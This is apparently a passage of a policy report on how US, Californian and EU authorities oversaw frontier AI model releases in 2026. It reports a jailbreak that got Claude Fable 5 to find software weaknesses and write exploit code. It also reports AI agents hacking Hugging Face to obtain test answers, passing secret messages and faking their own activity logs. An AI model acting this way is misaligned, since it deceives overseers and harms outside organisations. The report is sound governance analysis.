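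The commitments had no penalty attached, though the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about its practices. They were supposed to last until regulations covered much the same subjects. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required some reporting, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, leaving developers with the promises they had made to the previous administration.

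Their conduct since then has been mixed. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took several weeks to publish a safety report, and said the first release had been experimental. In May, Anthropic announced stronger protection for the weights of its new model, Claude Opus 4, under a policy it had written itself. Some American states have since legally required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, so part of what the companies once offered voluntarily no longer depends on who is president.

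## Informal control of model releases in the United States in 2026

Developers could neglect the promises they made at the White House in 2023 without losing sales. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter that forced it to withdraw its most powerful public model for nearly three weeks. The letter was a legal order, but the two sides ended the matter by negotiation. Meanwhile, officials persuaded OpenAI to limit a release without issuing an order.

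### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, officials can evaluate models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need these versions because they can learn little from a model's refusals about what it could do for someone who bypassed them. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, the office had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the Trump administration's priorities.

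On 21 May, President Trump was due to sign an executive order on testing, but the White House postponed the ceremony over worries that the order would hurt American competitiveness. The version he signed privately on 2 June cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners.

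The testing was voluntary, and the section on it does not authorise any compulsory licence for new models. But another clause preserves every department's existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later, so developers were still not free to release any model they chose.

### A letter that binds one company

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is meant for the general public, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

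American export law requires a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. It also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Published regulations usually list what needs a licence, but the Commerce Department can also send a company a private "is-informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, sometimes before publishing a wider restriction.

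The export control letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's own staff. In principle the company could have kept serving Americans, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, including American customers.

Unlike a summons, the letter was binding, and someone it harmed could challenge it in court. But as with a summons, officials addressed it to one company, kept the text private and published no conditions for lifting it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and didn't have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but according to Kessler, is-informed letters don't need their formal approval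 (S&P Global, 2026).

*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted officials' requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If so, the government went from a request to a worldwide shutdown within three days of the release. The enforcement pyramid has steps in between, and an obvious one would have been to set a deadline for fixing the flaw that worried officials.

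### The flaw that worried officials

Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software weaknesses despite its safeguards, a technique AI companies call a jailbreak. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, the administration's complaint was that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously after Amazon raised the problem.

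Kessler told the committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had gone to the White House. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said CAISI was responsible for such assessments. The government doesn't seem to have published any assessment of the jailbreak, so outsiders can't compare it with Anthropic's account.

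In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the letter, Anthropic complained that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The company later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the weakness. If these results are right, shutting down Fable did almost nothing to stop people from getting that particular help, because they could already get it from other models.

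Officials may have been worried about more than the one demonstration, since a bypass found within days might have suggested that a more serious one would follow. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting weaknesses, and only the safeguards keep Fable's users from those abilities. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find jailbreaks that work on a wide range of dangerous requests, though nobody had found one for Fable. It argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could release hardly any models.

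Just Security noted speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether the department had tested all models against the same standard and whether others with similar abilities remained on sale. They also asked who could restore access and by what criteria. Kessler's testimony a month later left most of these questions unanswered.

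### Did Commerce have the power?

The Commerce Department relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a power under a 2018 statute to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that allows it to send is-informed letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

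The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also never treated using a model over the internet as an export. Fable's users send requests to a data centre and get answers back, without receiving a copy of the model. The export-control bureau had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. Congress was considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have that power.

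The second ground also seems too narrow for what the letter did. Mayer Brown accepts that there was a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence services, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But a regulation about spies in particular countries is an odd basis for blocking ordinary users elsewhere, such as a nurse in Canada. The House members questioned the first ground as well, because the 2018 statute requires agencies to consult each other and notify the public before officials identify an emerging technology. Kessler's explanation of how is-informed letters work doesn't obviously resolve that objection.

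An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls by the end of the month, which probably left the court little to decide. Anthropic complied and negotiated, although it was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Suing might have taken longer than negotiating, and it would not have reassured officials who could write another letter.

Bove points out that Anthropic was also preparing a stock market listing. Investors would pay less for a company whose main product the government might switch off at any time. In the decision model's terms, both S, the cost of the sanction, and R, the value of good relations, were unusually high that month.

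### What Anthropic changed

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again without a licence. According to Bove, the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", but he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned on 1 July.

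By then Anthropic had changed one thing about its product and made several promises. Lutnick added that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

| Change or claim | Public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A new filter against the Amazon jailbreak | Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases | The government's own test results |
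| "Extraordinarily strong" safeguards overall | Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree | A statement or data from CAISI |
| Earlier government access to advanced models and their safeguards | Anthropic's public promise | How early, and whether officials can delay a release |
| Prompt warnings to officials about significant jailbreaks | Anthropic's public promise | A deadline, and a definition of "significant" |
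| Staff and computing power for joint research | Anthropic's public promise | Any amounts |
| "Alignment" with American interests | Lutnick's statement | What he meant by it |

The filter is the only documented safety change, and the evidence for it comes from Anthropic. A 99 per cent block rate also protects less against a persistent user than it might seem. If each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic thinks that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it can look for accounts that keep trying.

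When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic found could, among other models, identify the same weaknesses and write the same demonstration. Passing the request on may therefore not be much of a safeguard if Anthropic was wrong that the jailbreak was harmless. If Anthropic was right, the filter makes almost nobody safer and hinders programmers, because it now blocks more innocent requests.

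Anthropic says CAISI's researchers praised both the old safeguards and the new ones. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so if its staff thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, it is hard to see why the department shut the model down. The researchers may have reached that view only after the letter, or Anthropic may have overstated their praise.

The most useful result may be a proposal to score jailbreaks by severity, which Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Officials could use the scores to decide in advance when a warning, a deadline or a shutdown is justified. Anthropic has an interest in the details because, by its own account, the Amazon jailbreak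 would score very low on the first criterion.

### OpenAI's turn

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that it was limiting the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information, as cited in McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step and, Axios reports, considered such reviews unsustainable.

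| Release | What officials did | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Required an export licence | Offline for two weeks, then available to approved American organisations |
| Claude Fable 5 | Required an export licence | Offline for 19 days, and blocks more harmless requests since |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to start with approved customers | General release on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one |
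| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Received access before release | No known delay |

The contrast between the companies seems to support the third view, that talks work when officials have a sanction ready. Anthropic reportedly refused a request before any American developer had lost a model to an export control, while OpenAI agreed to one two weeks after seeing that happen. But OpenAI might have agreed even if Lutnick had never written to Anthropic. It was giving up less, since delaying a launch is easier than recalling a product that people already use, and it was on better terms with the administration. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a political committee aligned with President Trump in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

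The restrictions may have pushed some customers towards foreign models. Five Democratic senators warned in August that businesses abroad "will plan around that uncertainty" by delaying their use of American models or choosing Chinese ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University agreed that unpredictable policy makes the problem worse but thought cost was the main attraction of Chinese models (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). Businesses can also download and adapt many Chinese models, so no government can switch off the copies they already have.

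### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary testing framework. The White House announced on 3 August that it had met the deadline, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that it would not describe the contents. The next day officials went over the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already seen a draft and suggested changes, according to Politico.

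Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. However, there is no public list of participants, and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, found it unclear whether the text was final. The White House had not published the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and doesn't appear to have done so by early December.

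Outsiders know about the framework only from unnamed sources, who told reporters that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define either condition. They said developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready for release. Officials from several agencies would then review it in a secure environment, where the developer's staff would have limited access.

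The last term, a limit on internal use, could be the most important for safety. A developer can run a powerful model inside its own laboratory for months before releasing it, and limiting that use would go further than China's filing system does. But the limit would last at most 30 days and start when the model was almost finished, by which time staff might have been using earlier versions for months.

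The framework apparently leaves out models that anyone can download. This spares their developers a review, but Nolan reports that some of these developers fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The exclusion also covers many of the Chinese models that most worry US officials, although their developers would be unlikely to submit them voluntarily anyway.

Secrecy makes it very hard to judge whether the framework works. No later release seems to have met a public restriction like those of June, but a 30-day review could easily go unnoticed, because the company would just announce its model a month later. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026), a June report, states that CAISI was told to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models and send the results through internal channels. If the report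 is correct, CAISI can't give the public the missing information.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since the details of a hacking test could help people cheat on it or build a more dangerous model. But that risk doesn't explain why the government can't say which companies take part, how long reviews last or where a developer can object. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

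The administration tried a more public approach on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord. It followed a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into other companies' systems. The signatories agreed to work with independent auditors and try to keep their models from hacking in unintended ways. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

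The accord is public but gives officials no way to punish a company that ignores it, while the framework may be backed by a real threat but is available to very few people. The Cato Institute, which generally prefers voluntary measures, objected in August to a "hidden, black-boxed evaluation framework" (Cato Institute, 2026). In October its analyst Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, was much more positive about the companies' published commitment with the White House, though he thought it left questions open.

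### Will developers report bad news?

Kessler told the House committee that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. This gives developers a strong reason to submit a model for testing, but a much weaker reason to tell officials about a flaw the tests might miss, because the flaw could get the model shut down.

Suppose a model earns $10 million a day, so a 19-day shutdown costs its developer $190 million. The developer finds a serious jailbreak. If it tells officials, there is a 10 per cent chance that they shut the model down, for an expected cost of $19 million. If it says nothing, there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody else reports the jailbreak, and then a 40 per cent chance of a shutdown. The overall chance of a shutdown is then 8 per cent and the expected cost about $15 million, so a developer that cared only about money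 would keep quiet. If officials were known to shut down models after only 2 per cent of developers' own reports, the expected cost of reporting would fall below $4 million, and the same developer would report the jailbreak.

These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's experience suggests that cooperation offered little protection. It had tested Fable's safeguards with the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute in the weeks before the launch, yet it received the letter three days after the launch. A developer could conclude that it gains little by letting officials examine its models. It could equally conclude that Anthropic's mistake was to resist the earlier request, and that OpenAI was able to release its model in 13 days because it cooperated.

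The letter also changes the incentives for outsiders who find flaws. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models but also builds its own, so some people will wonder about its motives even if its researchers acted in good faith. A competitor now knows that a well-placed warning can remove a rival's product from the market. An independent researcher who relies on a model might hesitate to report a jailbreak because the report could get the model withdrawn.

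Developers kept disclosing embarrassing incidents after June. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then disclosed three similar incidents of its own. Meta followed in August. This is some evidence against a general silence, but not very strong, because these incidents had outside victims who might have spoken first, whereas a developer could much more easily conceal a jailbreak that only it knew about.

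AI developers may be cooperating less with Britain. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies were not going to let the AI Security Institute test new models in September, and that Anthropic had declined once in August. The Commerce letter is one possible reason, as a developer might not want to show a foreign government a model that the US government could restrict. The institute had also recently announced that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests, and either company might have disliked the publicity or wanted better controls before further testing.

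Nobody seems to have measured whether developers tell the American government less than they used to. CAISI could check whether the share of serious flaws reported by each developer, rather than found by outsiders, fell after June. A fall would suggest that developers had become more guarded.

Officials could reduce the risk by promising not to restrict a model over a flaw that its developer reports promptly and fixes within a set period, such as ten days. They would need an exception for flaws that could cause a catastrophe before they are fixed, and a severity scale like the one Anthropic proposed could define that exception. The promise would have to be public and hard to withdraw, because a developer deciding whether to report a flaw will remember that Lutnick reserved the right to change his mind.

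## What binding AI laws have changed at frontier developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, is a public law that covers every large developer and gives officials no power to stop a release. By contrast, the letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline was private, bound one company and took effect at once. The European Union's AI Act is stricter than SB 53, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

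### California's law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| Duty of a large developer | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Review it yearly, and publish and justify material changes within 30 days | Everyone |
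| Report on each new model's catastrophic risks and on outsiders' part in assessing them | By the day of release | Everyone |
| Summarise the catastrophic risks of using its models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The same office, or the police or another authority in urgent cases |

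The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks and protects staff who report dangers. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

That is little money for a frontier developer. If a model earns $10 million a day, a company gains $70 million by skipping a promised safety test to release it a week sooner. Even if a $1 million fine were guaranteed, it wouldn't deter the company unless the damage to its reputation was large or the skipped test somehow counted as more than 70 violations.

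Each developer also writes the framework it must follow. A company that runs eight outside tests has broken the law if it promised ten but not if it promised three, so a cautious legal department will want to promise fewer.

### Two sets of promises

Developers have responded by writing separate documents for legal compliance. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one, according to TensorFeed. Marchetti reports in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* that OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with a document that maps its practices onto the Californian and European requirements. The laws almost certainly led to these documents, but it is much less clear whether they changed how anyone in the laboratories worked.

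*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven developers' safety frameworks. Seventy-five per cent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Where the developer had published an account of the revision, readers could not have properly identified 64 per cent of the material changes from that account. For instance, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by the example of a model that doubled the pace of AI research. The new version omitted the doubling figure, while the announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened".

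SB 53 requires a justification for material changes, so unexplained changes should have become rarer in 2026. Readers couldn't identify 60 per cent of the changes in three revisions before the law took effect and 67 per cent in five afterwards. With so few revisions, the rise means little, and AI models did much of the coding with no second person to check Zhu's judgements. But Zhu plausibly attributes the lack of improvement to companies being able to justify a revision as a whole without listing what they changed.

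xAI published no account at all of its June 2026 revision, in which Zhu counted 44 material changes. Whether this broke SB 53 depends on whether xAI met the law's size thresholds and on what counts as a "material modification", which the law doesn't define. Still, a regulator could look into it with nothing more than a web browser.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged the first breach of California's law. It claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that might enable serious cyberattacks, without following its own safety framework (Fortune, 2026). California doesn't appear to have brought a case. The outcome of one would be hard to predict, because what counts as violating a framework "remains legally unclear", as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) put it shortly before the law took effect.

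### An escape below the threshold

About 700 AI agents took part when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, looking for the answers to a hacking test. Agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

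Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law excludes this deception only when it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a broader exclusion that covers the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and nobody had told the agents to fake their logs. A lawyer could therefore argue that OpenAI had to report the incident, if the deception raised the risk enough. The state took the other view, which the wording easily allows.

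The public doesn't know how many incidents developers have reported, because the reports are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must start producing anonymised yearly summaries in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". ARI, an advocacy group, had complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law included no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

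OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to make the law stricter. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing and to meet higher security standards. OpenAI was already paying for such safeguards, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". Like the Chinese delivery platforms that welcomed limits on subsidies, it would benefit if its rivals had to adopt them too.

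### What investigators learned

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If this is right, investigators with legal powers learned of about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had told the public about. However, the two totals may count different things, and OpenAI may have discovered some incidents after publishing its list.

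The claims that Xinhua describes rest on California's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law also covers unlawful business practices, so the state could use a breach of SB 53 to support that claim. The penalties are small. At $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, 80 violations would cost $400,000 in total. But the state also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged violations, and SB 53 provides for neither. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

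### Talks and formal requests in Brussels

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and secure them, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The Commission can now inspect a model, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with €20 billion in sales, the maximum is €600 million. If skipping a safety test gained it €70 million, a 12 per cent chance of that fine would outweigh the gain.

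*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that developers who follow a voluntary code of practice are presumed to meet the Act's requirements, though they may show compliance in another way. Signatories must send their safety framework to the Commission's AI Office. They must also send each update within five business days, with a note of how and why the framework changed. At the start of 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

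Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. More than 30 companies received them. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the questions about copyright and transparency were aimed especially at companies that had stayed away from the AI Office's voluntary talks. If so, companies have a good reason to attend the talks, since those that skip them can expect a formal demand. The Commission can also fine a company for answering a formal request with half-truths, but may not be able to do so for half-truths told in an ordinary conversation.

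The Commission used the same mixture after the summer's hacking incidents. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to "get their house in order". He also said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny (*EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The enforcement pyramid should begin this way, but as of early December the Commission doesn't appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers.

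Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One likely difficulty is that at least one of the OpenAI models involved was unreleased, and the Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market. If the Act's duties don't extend to tests inside an American laboratory, "close contact" may be the Commission's best tool there.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

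New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, so neither has a compliance record yet. Like SB 53, both cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits would partly address ARI's complaint about verification. California's SB 1047 would also have required them, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

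US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill's penalties could reach $250,000 per violation per day. At that rate, a violation that lasted a year could cost about $91 million.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only if officials showed a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Officials probably could not have met this standard for Fable 5 in June if Anthropic was right that other models could produce the same demonstration. The standard might also prevent the government from blocking a model whose dangers were serious but several months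 away.

### Laws and promises on the same subjects

| Subject | Earlier promise | What the laws add | What is known so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Twelve developers published them after a 2024 summit in Seoul | California makes developers follow them, and signatories of the EU code send in updates | New compliance documents, but most material changes to existing commitments weaken them |
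| Incident reports | In 2023 developers promised the White House to share information about risks | Duties to report, backed by penalties | California's reports are confidential, and the state said the Hugging Face hack didn't require one |
| Outside testing | In 2023 developers promised that outsiders would test models before release | California makes developers disclose how far outsiders took part, and the EU code requires outside evaluation if signatories can find qualified assessors | Developers still largely set the terms |

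OpenAI's own investigation of the hack illustrates the last row. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine what its agents had done, but only over 18 days, although it had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to let the researchers in, so they had little bargaining power.

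The first row is poor evidence that laws work, because the frameworks came before the laws. According to the text of SB 53, major developers had already made them standard practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules, found that modest bills that matched industry practice became law while the toughest ones failed. A researcher who counted published frameworks in 2026 would probably find high compliance, but might have found much the same if California had passed no law.

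A fairer test would look at duties that went beyond what companies were already doing, such as California's requirement that developers regularly summarize the risks from internal use of their models. If a company restricted how its staff used a model because it had to report those risks, the law would have changed something important. But the summaries are confidential. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that officials can't easily check them without access to the models, but expects developers to have little incentive to mislead, partly because they must also publish how they manage these risks.

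SB 53 relies on developers to design their own safeguards and on officials to check them. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, but note that California still has to decide how detailed a framework should be and how to sort incident reports. Until then, an official who finds a framework not detailed enough may have little choice but to call the company and ask for more. The official would have more leverage than the Canadian ministers had with OpenAI, because a developer that gives a misleading answer about catastrophic risk can face a penalty. But the two sides would still have to discuss what the law requires, much as American banks cut their risky loans only after regulators had explained what the guidance meant.
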